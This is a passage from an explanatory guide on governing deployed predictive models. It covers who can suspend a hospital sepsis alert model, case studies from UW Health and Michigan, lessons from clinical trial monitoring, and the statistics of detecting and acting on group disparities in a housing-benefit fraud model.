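| Who receives the data | Each month the quality analyst sends a table of missed deteriorations and false pages, by sex, age, ethnicity and first language, to the committee chair, the model's clinical owner and the chief nurse. The chief nurse also gets a daily count of pages. |
| Who recommends | The clinical owner, the analyst, or any nurse or doctor who uses the model. |
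| Who decides | The committee chair, or a named deputy if the chair doesn't answer within an hour. Either can suspend the model alone for 14 days. Only the committee can extend the suspension or retire the model. |
| Who carries out the stop | The on-call IT engineer turns off the pages within an hour and tells the wards. The model keeps scoring patients in the background. |
| Who may overrule | Only the chief medical officer, in writing and with reasons, with a copy to the hospital board. The vendor and the finance director may comment. |
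| Time allowed | The same day for an urgent safety report, and ten working days for a monthly table that crosses a trigger. If nobody has decided by then, the engineer turns off the pages. |
| Fallback process | Nurses work out a standard early warning score by hand every four hours, and each shift gets an extra rapid-response nurse. Wards practise this twice a year. |
| Restart conditions | A written explanation of the fault, 30 days of background scores within the limits for every group, and a committee vote. The pages return on one ward first. |
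| Records | IT preserves the logs, the model version and its settings. The chair files the reasons for the decision. |

This charter makes stopping the model easier than restarting it. One person can stop it, because a mistaken suspension lasts at most two weeks before the committee reviews it. But a two-week suspension can still harm patients if the model catches cases that the hand-calculated score would miss. The extent of the harm depends on how much the model was helping, and Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) noted in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that research had not shown sepsis warning systems to improve patients' outcomes reliably. A hospital with strong evidence that its model saves lives might let the chair suspend it alone for only 48 hours, or require her to try a restriction first.

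The deadline removes the benefit of delay, because the pages stop if the committee does nothing. Under the EU rules, an agency could leave a table of bad results "under review" and keep its model running. But a clerical delay could also shut down a good model, so the hospital needs the deputy and should keep the list of triggers short.

Background scoring gives the committee evidence to judge at the end of a suspension. If the model stopped scoring altogether, the hospital would have no new results from its own patients and would have to rely on the vendor's assurances. But background scoring also produces warnings that the hospital does not pass on to the wards. A team at Duke University's hospital faced the same problem when it ran a new sepsis model silently before launch. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the clinical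 leaders who tested the output were told to call the ward if a patient needed immediate action. A suspended model would need a similar rule, though calling the ward too often would in effect end the suspension.

The records entry is based on two proposals. Gaube and colleagues recommend formally documenting findings, reasons and decisions. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients* proposes that, after an incident, the hospital suspends access, preserves evidence and investigates, while the developer patches the model or returns it to an earlier version.

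### UW Health's committee

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee at the authors' own institution, UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. UW Health started with a separate working group for each model. As the number of models grew, it needed a view of all of them, so it created the Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee. The committee vets each proposed model and sets up a subcommittee to test it. After launch, the subcommittee keeps meeting to monitor results and reports to the committee.

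The committee includes physicians, nurses, data scientists, IT staff, clinical quality staff, a law professor and staff from the diversity, equity and inclusion office. Its principles call for statistical measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches) and positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct). They also call for measures of the alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health.

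It covers any model that affects clinical care, including models that predict length of stay or manage beds. It doesn't cover models that predict whether patients will pay their bills, and it may not cover AI inside an approved medical device if the hospital can't modify the AI and its performance is well understood. Excluding these devices makes sense for retraining but less sense for suspension, because a hospital can stop using a device it can't modify. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside a broader product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm.

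By August 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications. The non-deployment was a model that the committee kept out of clinical use after it performed poorly in testing. In other cases UW Health replaced a working model with a better version. The two retired models had worked properly, but the hospital no longer needed them. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing, which made the forecast unnecessary.

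Liao and colleagues define retirement to exclude removal for errors or poor performance, and they report no such removals. They take the replacements and retirements as proof that monitoring works. The replacements are reasonable evidence, because the committee had to measure the old version to know that the new one was better. The retirements are weaker evidence, since managers could tell without a subcommittee that they no longer needed a staffing forecast. Their account doesn't show whether the committee would act against a model that clinicians rely on but that fails one group of patients more often.

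### The sepsis model at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts to clinicians because nurses reported getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first Covid patient between three and four weeks earlier. The model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates the chance that an inpatient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital's alerts went off when the score reached 6.

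The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the letter, chaired the committee. Piatek's article on the hospital's own news site, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, names Singh as head of its Clinical Intelligence Committee. The letter is therefore a first-hand account of who decided, but not an independent judgment of whether the decision was right.

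Published accounts differ about what was wrong with the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues call them "spurious" and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the patients it now scores. Covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who include Singh, counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems but did not test whether the alerts were correct. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before each system's first Covid case and the third week after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

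The accounts also use different words for the hospital's action. The letter says the committee decided to "decommission" the model, while Wong and colleagues and Piatek describe a pause. None of them gives conditions or a date for restarting it.

The nurses' workload, rather than outcome data, prompted the stop. Singh told Piatek that nurses said alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". That was a good enough reason to stop, because an alert that nobody has time to answer does not help the patient. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have led to the wrong care for someone with Covid.

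A written trigger might have led Michigan to act a little sooner. Before the pandemic, the average hospital in the study had about 40 alerts a day. A limit of 50 a day would have tripped in the fourth week after the first Covid case, about when Michigan acted, so the nurses were about as fast as a simple count. A 13% limit on the share of patients with an alert would have tripped a week earlier, because wards were emptying while alerts rose. These limits were chosen with hindsight, and hospitals varied widely around the averages.

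*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* proposes setting an "alert budget" before launch. A lasting rise in alerts without a matching rise in clinical action would prompt retuning, a redesign of the workflow or a review of whether to remove the system. Duke's team could have based such a budget on its agreement that one rapid-response nurse should receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

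### How clinical trials separate the reviewer from the sponsor

Michigan's committee was part of the hospital that used the model, but large clinical trials often give the equivalent job to outsiders. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who have no role in running the trial and no financial stake in its result. A separate statistician gives the committee interim results for the treatment and control groups, which the sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't see. The committee advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would struggle to justify ignoring a safety warning.

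The committee and the sponsor agree on the committee's charter before it sees any results. The charter covers conflicts of interest, the timing of meetings, access to the data, voting and how the committee delivers its advice. It may also include statistical stopping rules. In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of women's health after menopause, recommended ending its trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early. Breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall harms outweighed the benefits. The government funder stopped the trial.

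A deployer could copy much of this. It could write the charter before the first table of results arrives, have the figures prepared by someone who isn't paid from the model's budget, and record the committee's advice before the decision-maker responds. Full independence is harder to copy. A sponsor can pay for a committee for one trial, but a hospital with fifty models can't easily find fifty panels of outsiders. Its own committee may also have mixed aims. UW Health's committee, for example, exists partly to help clinicians adopt AI.

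The two settings also produce different evidence. A trial assigns patients to treatment or control at random, so the committee can see roughly what would have happened without the treatment. Our housing agency has no control group. The two groups in its table may differ in many ways besides how the model treats them, and the director can't tell from the table whether caseworkers without the model would treat claimants born abroad any better.

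A trial also has a planned end and a fairly stable protocol, whereas a deployed model may run for ten years while its software, users and population change. Patients in a stopped trial can usually return to ordinary care, but an agency that has used automated screening for ten years may no longer be able to return to the process it used before.

### From approval to retirement

The best time to write the charter is before the organisation signs a contract, while it can still decline the purchase. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that governance begin before purchase and that high-risk tools have a plan for returning to an earlier version. The approval should also name the version, patients and alert threshold it covers. Otherwise, approval of "the sepsis model" could also cover versions the vendor releases later.

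In the first months, a silent run lets the hospital test the model and the flow of data before anyone relies on them. Duke's lasted three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. The data can still stop arriving later, for example because an analyst leaves or an update to the records software breaks the monthly report. The committee may then assume that no report means no problems. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that seems to run normally while becoming less useful. A simple safeguard is to treat a missing table as a trigger, with the same ten-day deadline as a table that shows bad results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford Health Care monitors system integrity as well as performance and impact,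 under a framework that requires specific actions when a system fails.

A new version of a model needs a new approval. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, but it still produced many false alarms. A good result at one hospital was a poor guide to performance at another, so the researchers recommend local testing. Besides accepting or refusing a new version outright, the committee can approve it conditionally or refer it to clinicians, as in *AEGIS*, a proposed system for reviewing updates to medical AI.

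A model's performance can also get worse when the model itself hasn't changed. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, describes a model for rheumatoid arthritis that scored 0.91 on the same kind of ranking test (where 0.5 is guesswork) with data from a university hospital, but 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. Another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data software. The charter should therefore list events that prompt an immediate review, such as a merger, a new records system or a new laboratory test. For our housing agency, these might include a change in the benefit rules. The letter also recommends that committees make it easy for clinicians to report concerns, and that they tell those clinicians what happened as a result.

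When staff leave, the power to stop can disappear with them. If the charter names only Dr Smith, and Dr Smith has moved to another hospital, the analyst is sending the table to an inbox nobody reads. It helps to give the power to a post rather than a person, and to name a deputy, but somebody still has to notice when both posts are empty. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes how NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, used to review its decision-support alerts only from time to time and kept the inventory in a spreadsheet. It then moved the inventory to a system that can prompt each alert's owner to review how often the alert fires and to record the review. The committee can see which reviews are missing, and so which alerts may have lost their owner.

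The vendor may control the switch that turns a model off. In ONC's survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. If such a model runs on the vendor's servers, the on-call engineer may have to file a support request and wait. The contract should give the hospital its own switch or require the vendor to turn the model off within hours. It should also guarantee access to logs and scores, require advance notice of new versions, and let the hospital suspend the model for safety reasons without penalty. The hospital should test the switch before it signs.

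A hospital has the most leverage over these terms at purchase and renewal, but it may have little even then if replacing the vendor would mean replacing its whole records system. It should therefore have a workaround it controls, such as blocking the pager messages. Renewal can also force the hospital to decide whether to keep the model. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that change over time and whose performance nobody can monitor. The licence would expire after a short period unless the system passed a new evaluation. The hospital would then have to justify keeping the model, and a distracted committee could not leave it running by default.

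The fallback process often weakens slowly. Once a model has worked for several years, managers cut the posts it made unnecessary, and new staff never learn to do the work by hand. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* quotes a Canadian government directive that requires contingency plans or backup systems in case an automated decision system is unavailable, but a written plan doesn't keep staff in practice. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* warns that abrupt changes can create new safety risks if clinicians have adapted to a system, and that the system's links to records software may make it hard to return to an earlier version. If staff have no fallback, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) predicts that they will improvise and leave no record of what they did.

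Regular drills help, but our housing agency could do better by sending a random 5% of claims to caseworkers without a score. This would keep the caseworkers in practice and give the director something like a trial's control group for comparing honest claimants' waiting times with and without the model. A hospital would need ethical review before withholding alerts at random, since some patients might come to harm without them.

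Agencies should also plan how to retire a model. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* recommends that they transfer the data, write down what they learned and tell the people concerned. The agency should keep the outcome data as long as the law allows, because claimants may complain about wrongful flags long after the model is retired.

### Hospitals without the staff to do this

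Many hospitals would struggle to follow the charter. IHI writes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies along with US regulations and identified unequal capacity for governance as one of four critical gaps.

ONC's survey gives the clearest figures. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, monitoring after launch and checks for bias varied with the type of hospital. The percentages below appear to count hospitals that checked all or most of their models:

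| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Monitored after launch | Checked for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 53% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 61% |
| Rural | 51% | 50% |
| Urban | 62% | 61% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a larger system matters more here than its size or location. This suggests that small hospitals benefit from sharing staff and expertise, although hospitals in systems may also differ from independent ones in wealth. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half of those invited responded. Some hospitals that monitor their models may have nobody with the power to stop them, so the share with a working arrangement could be lower.

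The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes a study with similar results. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a system. The researchers suggested that other hospitals may not have done so because of cost, a lack of technical skill or a belief that nobody required testing. The study is probably not independent confirmation, because its figures on where hospitals got their models match those in ONC's 2023 survey.

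Small hospitals can't count on vendors to monitor AI tools for them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

A very small hospital also has too few patients to detect a disparity on its own, even if its staff are skilled. If thirty of its patients deteriorate suddenly in a year and three of them don't speak English, one missed case changes that group's miss rate by 33 percentage points. Several hospitals that use the same model could pool their results and pay one analyst to produce a joint table, while each hospital's medical director kept the power to switch off the local copy. In the meantime, a small hospital can count its daily alerts and give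 nurses an easy way to complain. Michigan's committee acted on little more than alert counts and complaints. However, neither would reveal that a model was missing more patients in one group than in another.

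## How outcome data can justify a decision to stop

A reviewer has to compare rates across groups to find out whether a system's errors fall more heavily on one of them. Thirty other agencies license the housing-benefit model. One is smaller than our director's agency, and about half its claimants were born abroad. Its reviewer, who has the power to suspend the model, collects ten months of results. A claim counts as invalid if anything is wrong with it, whether fraud or a mistake on the form. We assume for now that the agency eventually learns whether each claim was valid.

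| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,100 | 1,150 |
| Valid claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Invalid claims | 100 | 150 |
| Invalid claims flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Invalid claims missed | 20 | 30 |

### Measures of disparity

The wrongful-flag rate is 8% (80 out of 1,000) for people born in the country and 12% for people born abroad. The missed-case rate, or false negative rate, is the share of invalid claims that the model fails to flag, and it is 20% in both groups.

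The selection rate is the share of all the people in a group who get the favourable result. Here the favourable result is payment without an investigation, which 85% of native-born claimants and 79% of claimants born abroad received. A reviewer can calculate the selection rate without knowing whether the model was right, and so without waiting for investigations to end.

A model is calibrated by group if its scores match the actual rates within each group. For example, if it gives some claims a 30% chance of being invalid, about 30% of them should turn out to be invalid in each group. A related measure, predictive parity, is met when the same share of flagged claims is correctly flagged in each group. In this table, half of the flags in each group are correct.

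The provider could therefore correctly say that a flag is equally reliable whoever receives it, even though, as an advice centre could point out, innocent people born abroad are one and a half times as likely to have their rent money held as those born in the country.

The best-known numerical limit applies to selection rates. Hiring guidelines from the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* calls this ratio a general convention across fairness research.

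The four-fifths rule works badly with both small and large numbers of cases. The earlier hiring example breaks the rule with a ratio of 75%, although one more invitation would have closed the gap. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often produced such false alarms when the groups did not really differ, and adding a significance test removed many of them. At our smaller agency, the ratio between the shares of people paid is 93%, which passes the rule, although chance would almost never produce a difference that large with so many claims. If the reviewer instead compared the shares of people flagged, 15% and 21%, the lower would be about 70% of the higher, and the same data would fail the rule.

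Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. US courts use both the ratio and significance tests, which often give opposite results.

### Why the measures conflict

The argument between the provider and the advice centre has already happened over COMPAS, an American tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right, and that one followed from the other. She used this equation:

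$$\text{wrongful-flag rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-\text{missed-case rate})$$

The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who are positive cases, and *PPV* is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different base rates, their false positive rates, their false negative rates, or both must differ. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

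At our agency, there are 0.10 invalid claims for every valid one among people born in the country and 0.15 among people born abroad, perhaps because foreign documents lead to more mistakes. With half of flags correct and a fifth of invalid claims missed in each group, the equation gives the share of valid claims wrongly flagged as 0.10 × 1 × 0.8 = 8% for people born in the country and 0.15 × 1 × 0.8 = 12% for people born abroad. Suppose an engineer cuts the wrongful flags for people born abroad from 120 to 80 per 1,000 valid claims. If half of flags are still to be correct, the model can catch only 80 of that group's 150 invalid claims, so it misses 47% instead of 20%. If it somehow still catches 120, then 60% of flags are correct for people born abroad and 50% for everyone else.

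Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Let valid claims have an average score of *a* and invalid claims an average score of *b*, the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, each group's average score must equal its base rate, so

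$$p\,b+(1-p)\,a=p$$

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly. Calibration and equal average scores are therefore both possible only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all the conditions can be nearly satisfied only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

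The size of the conflict depends on the model's accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves that for a score that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the miscalibration and the imbalance in scores equals a fixed "total unfairness budget". The budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by a difference in group shares. At our agency, people born abroad make 60% of invalid claims and 50% of valid ones, so the budget is a tenth of the mean squared error. If a provider retunes the model without making it more accurate, it only moves the unfairness from one measure to another. A model with half the error would have half the budget. Unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, so individual parts can be large even when the total is small.

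There are ways around the theorems, but they have drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and found that a separate cut-off for each group could close the gap in error rates, which no single cut-off did. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) kept COMPAS's scores calibrated while equalising error rates in the decisions based on them. For our agency, this would probably mean treating two people with the same evidence differently because of where they were born, which discrimination law may forbid. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that error rates and predictive parity can both be equal when people change their behaviour in response to the rule, but a reviewer can't rely on that happening by next quarter.

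*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using the wrongful-flag rate as a test of fairness, partly because a calibrated score tends to produce unequal rates when base rates differ, even if it treats similar evidence alike. This is a good reason not to call the agency's gap proof of bias in the model, but a weaker reason to leave the model running. Whatever the cause, 40 extra innocent people had their payments held, and the reviewer's job includes deciding whether that harm is acceptable.

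Somebody therefore has to choose the measure, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise each side can pick the measure that suits it, with the provider choosing predictive parity and the advice centre choosing wrongful flags. The choice should depend on the main harm. An agency that withholds innocent people's rent money should probably put the wrongful-flag rate first, while a hospital whose model misses deteriorating patients should put the missed-case rate first. The reviewer should still see the other measures, because a repair that improves one can make another worse.

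### How many people it takes to see a gap

The wrongful-flag rates of 8% and 12% could be a coincidence. To check, the reviewer divides the gap by its standard error, which gives a figure called *z*:

$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $\bar p$ is the rate in both groups combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people with valid claims. By convention, a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, which means a fair model would produce a *z* that extreme only 5% of the time.

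After two months, the agency has 200 valid claims from each group, with 16 wrongful flags in one group and 24 in the other. The gap is four percentage points, its standard error is three points, and *z* is about 1.3. A fair model would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. After ten months, the agency has 1,000 valid claims from each group. The gap is still four points, but its standard error is now 1.3 points and *z* is about 3.0. A fair model would produce a gap at least this large about 0.3% of the time.

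The result after two months doesn't show that the model is fair. The 95% confidence interval runs from a two-point gap in favour of people born abroad to a ten-point gap against them. Even if the true rates are 8% and 12%, a test with 200 people per group will detect the difference only about 27% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the test's power, and usually aim for 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number needed, which for two equal groups comes to

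$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

If the wrongful-flag rates are 8% and 12%, the agency needs about 880 people with valid claims in each group, or nearly nine months of claims. People with invalid claims don't count toward that number because they can't be wrongly flagged.

Differences in the missed-case rate take longer to detect. To distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%, the agency would need about 290 invalid claims from each group. It gets 100 in ten months from people born in the country, so the comparison would take almost two and a half years, even though the difference is more than twice as large as the earlier one.

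Singh and colleagues' formula can also include a tolerance. To show that the true gap exceeds a tolerance of two points, the agency needs four times as many people, about 3,500 per group. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might reverse the test and assume the model is unfair unless the data show otherwise. The reversed test would suit a restart condition. If a repaired model really has a rate of 8% in both groups, the agency would need about 1,000 valid claims per group for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the gap is under three points. The 30 days of background scores in our hospital's charter might be far too little data for the hospital's smaller groups.

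### Small groups and combinations of groups

A large majority group can't make up for a small minority group. If the agency had 200 valid claims from people born abroad, an unlimited number from people born in the country would raise the statistical power only from 27% to 41%. To reach 80%, the agency would need at least about 520 valid claims from people born abroad, however large the comparison group.

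Groups defined by several traits are smaller still. If the reviewer divides the 1,000 valid claims from people born abroad by sex and three age bands, she has six groups of about 167 people. Dividing the claims from people born in the country the same way gives her twelve groups in total. If she tests each at the 5% level, she has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is fair. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by twelve, but each comparison then needs about 1,540 people per group instead of 880.

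Examining combinations of traits could still let an agency restrict a model for one group instead of suspending it for everyone. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) examined every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, and traced the high wrongful-flag rate for black defendants mainly to the younger ones. But software that searches for the worst-treated group also needs to be checked for false alarms. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), one such tool, SliceLine, could detect real differences only at settings that severely inflated its false-positive rate.

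Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, recommend starting with combinations of characteristics for which there is already evidence of poor performance. For rare groups, they suggest a statistical model that also uses results from related groups. For example, an estimate for older women born abroad would draw partly on results for older women and for people born abroad. This makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the average, so it may hide a problem that affects only that combination. Pooling results with other agencies that use the AI system avoids this, provided they use it in the same way.

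If a group is too small for any of these methods, the reviewer can read every wrongly flagged file from it. Twelve files with the same misread document are good evidence of a fault, even though twelve flags are too few to calculate a useful rate.

### Checking more than once

The reviewer shouldn't wait ten months to look at the data, because innocent people's payments are on hold in the meantime. But if she tests the accumulated results every month and acts the first time *z* passes 1.96, a fair model has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of ten tests. The chance would be 40% if she tested each month's claims separately. It is lower with accumulated results because successive tests use mostly the same claims.

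*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) showed in simulations that a standard method designed for a single test kept false alarms to its 10% target when used once, but quickly exceeded that target under continuous monitoring.

Clinical trials deal with this by using group-sequential boundaries, which set a stricter limit for each look so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same limit every time. The O'Brien–Fleming version demands overwhelming evidence early on and relaxes towards the end. Here is how they would apply to our agency if the rates stayed at 8% and 12% throughout:

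| Month | Valid claims per group so far | *z* | Limit with no correction | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 800 | 2.67 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.98 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.09 |

Either correction would make the reviewer wait until about month 7 or 8 to act, instead of month 5, and roughly 12 more people born abroad would have their payments held as a result. Pocock's limits suit a system that could do serious harm in its first weeks, because they allow an early stop at a lower *z*.

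Both versions require the agency to fix the number of looks in advance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test without that restriction. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the model is unfair. At our agency, she could pair each valid claim from someone born abroad with one from the other group, and stake a fifth of her money on each pair. She gains 20% if the model flags only the claimant born abroad, loses 20% if it flags only the other claimant, and otherwise keeps what she has. If the model is fair, she can't expect to make money, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 times her starting amount is at most 5%, however often she looks. If the model flags 12% of valid claims from people born abroad and 8% of the others, she would reach that point after about 680 pairs on average. The paper's own method adjusts the stake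 as results come in, so nobody has to guess the best stake beforehand.

A model that runs for years needs a rule with no planned end. Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, plot a figure each period and raise an alarm if it falls outside set limits, commonly three standard errors on either side of the expected value. With 300 valid claims per group each quarter, our agency's chart would have limits of about 7.3 points, so a steady four-point gap would usually stay inside them. A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, persistent gaps. Each quarter, the reviewer subtracts two points from the gap and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. She acts if the total passes five. A four-point gap adds about two points each quarter, so the total usually passes five in the third quarter.

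| Quarterly rule | Average time to detect a four-point gap | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 7.3 points once | About 3 years | About 185 years |
| Gap above 3 points in two consecutive quarters | About 1 year | About 23 years |
| Running total above 5 | About 10 months | About 34 years |

The middle row shows the rule our director considered earlier. It does nearly as well as the cumulative chart and is much easier to explain to a finance department, which may matter more than the small difference in performance. It would do worse at an agency with fewer claims, because chance alone would often push the gap above three points.

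Whichever chart the agency uses, the centre line should be zero or the largest gap the agency is willing to accept. If the agency uses the model's own past results as the baseline, a disparity that has existed since launch will always look normal.

### Separate thresholds for restriction and suspension

The 5% level is only a convention and doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A threshold for action should depend on the harm from acting when the model is fair and the harm from waiting when it isn't.

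Suppose the agency values the harm of one wrongful six-week hold at €1,500. If the four-point gap is real, it will mean 40 extra holds over the next ten months, costing claimants €60,000. The agency could restrict the model by taking claims with foreign payslips out of it, which would cost €6,000 in staff time and prevent half of the extra holds. Suspending the model would prevent all of them but cost €30,000 in staff time and missed fraud. If *q* is the probability that the gap is real, the expected costs are:

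- keep the model running: €60,000 × *q*
- restrict it: €6,000 + €30,000 × *q*
- suspend it: €30,000

Restricting is cheaper than doing nothing once *q* exceeds 20%, and suspending is cheaper than restricting once *q* exceeds 80%. In general, if *H* is the harm from waiting, *R* and *S* are the costs of restriction and suspension, and *r* is the share of the harm that restriction prevents, the two thresholds are

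$$q_{restrict}=\frac{R}{rH}\qquad\qquad q_{suspend}=\frac{S-R}{(1-r)H}$$

The reviewer can't read *q* off a significance test. A *z* of 3.0 means that a fair model would rarely produce such a result, which is different from the probability that this model is fair. To get that, she needs a starting estimate. Say that one in ten models like this one has a four-point gap and the rest have none. The results after two months are about 2.4 times as likely if the gap is real as if there is none, which raises *q* from 10% to 21%. After ten months they are 85 times as likely, and *q* is 90%. (When the observed gap is exactly four points, the ratio is $e^{z^2/2}$.)

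On these figures, the agency should restrict the model after two months, when *z* is only 1.3 and the result would not be significant on a conventional test. It should suspend the model in about the ninth month, when *q* passes 80%. Frequent checking adds little risk of suspending a fair model, because a likelihood ratio behaves like the sceptic's winnings. For *q* to rise from a starting estimate of 10% to 80%, the ratio has to reach 36, and the chance that it ever does so for a fair model is at most about one in 36.

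The starting estimate matters most when there is little data. A reviewer who began at 30% would have reached 51% after two months and 97% after ten, so she and a more trusting colleague would disagree at first and then largely agree. The cost assigned to a wrongful hold is even more open to dispute. If it were €750 instead of €1,500, suspension would never be cheaper than restriction. An agency should write down both numbers before launch, and claimants should probably have some say in the cost assigned to a wrongful hold.

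The calculation also assumes that caseworkers without the model would treat both groups equally. If their decisions produced half the gap, suspension would cost five times as much as restriction and prevent no more harm.

Kumar and Varshney propose a simpler set of responses for AI in facial surgery. Minor deterioration leads to closer monitoring, moderate to recalibration, and severe to suspension for the affected uses. A fall below the minimum performance for any one group counts as severe. They want each institution to set its own limits in advance, because there is no empirical basis for universal ones. They suggest retraining when performance differs between groups by more than 5%, but describe their benchmarks as starting points for debate. Our agency's gap would be just below that threshold.

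### Outcomes that nobody checked

In reality, the agency investigates only flagged claims. It knows that 80 of the 160 flags on native-born claimants were wrong, but it paid the other 940 claims without checking them and never learns that 20 were invalid. The agency therefore doesn't know its missed-case rate, which appears to be zero in its records.

Missing outcomes distort the wrongful-flag rate less. If the reviewer counts every unflagged claim as valid, she gets 7.8% and 11.7% instead of 8% and 12%. The error is small because few unflagged claims are invalid, but it would be much larger in a service where most problems go undetected. In hiring and lending, the missing outcomes are those of rejected applicants. An employer, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

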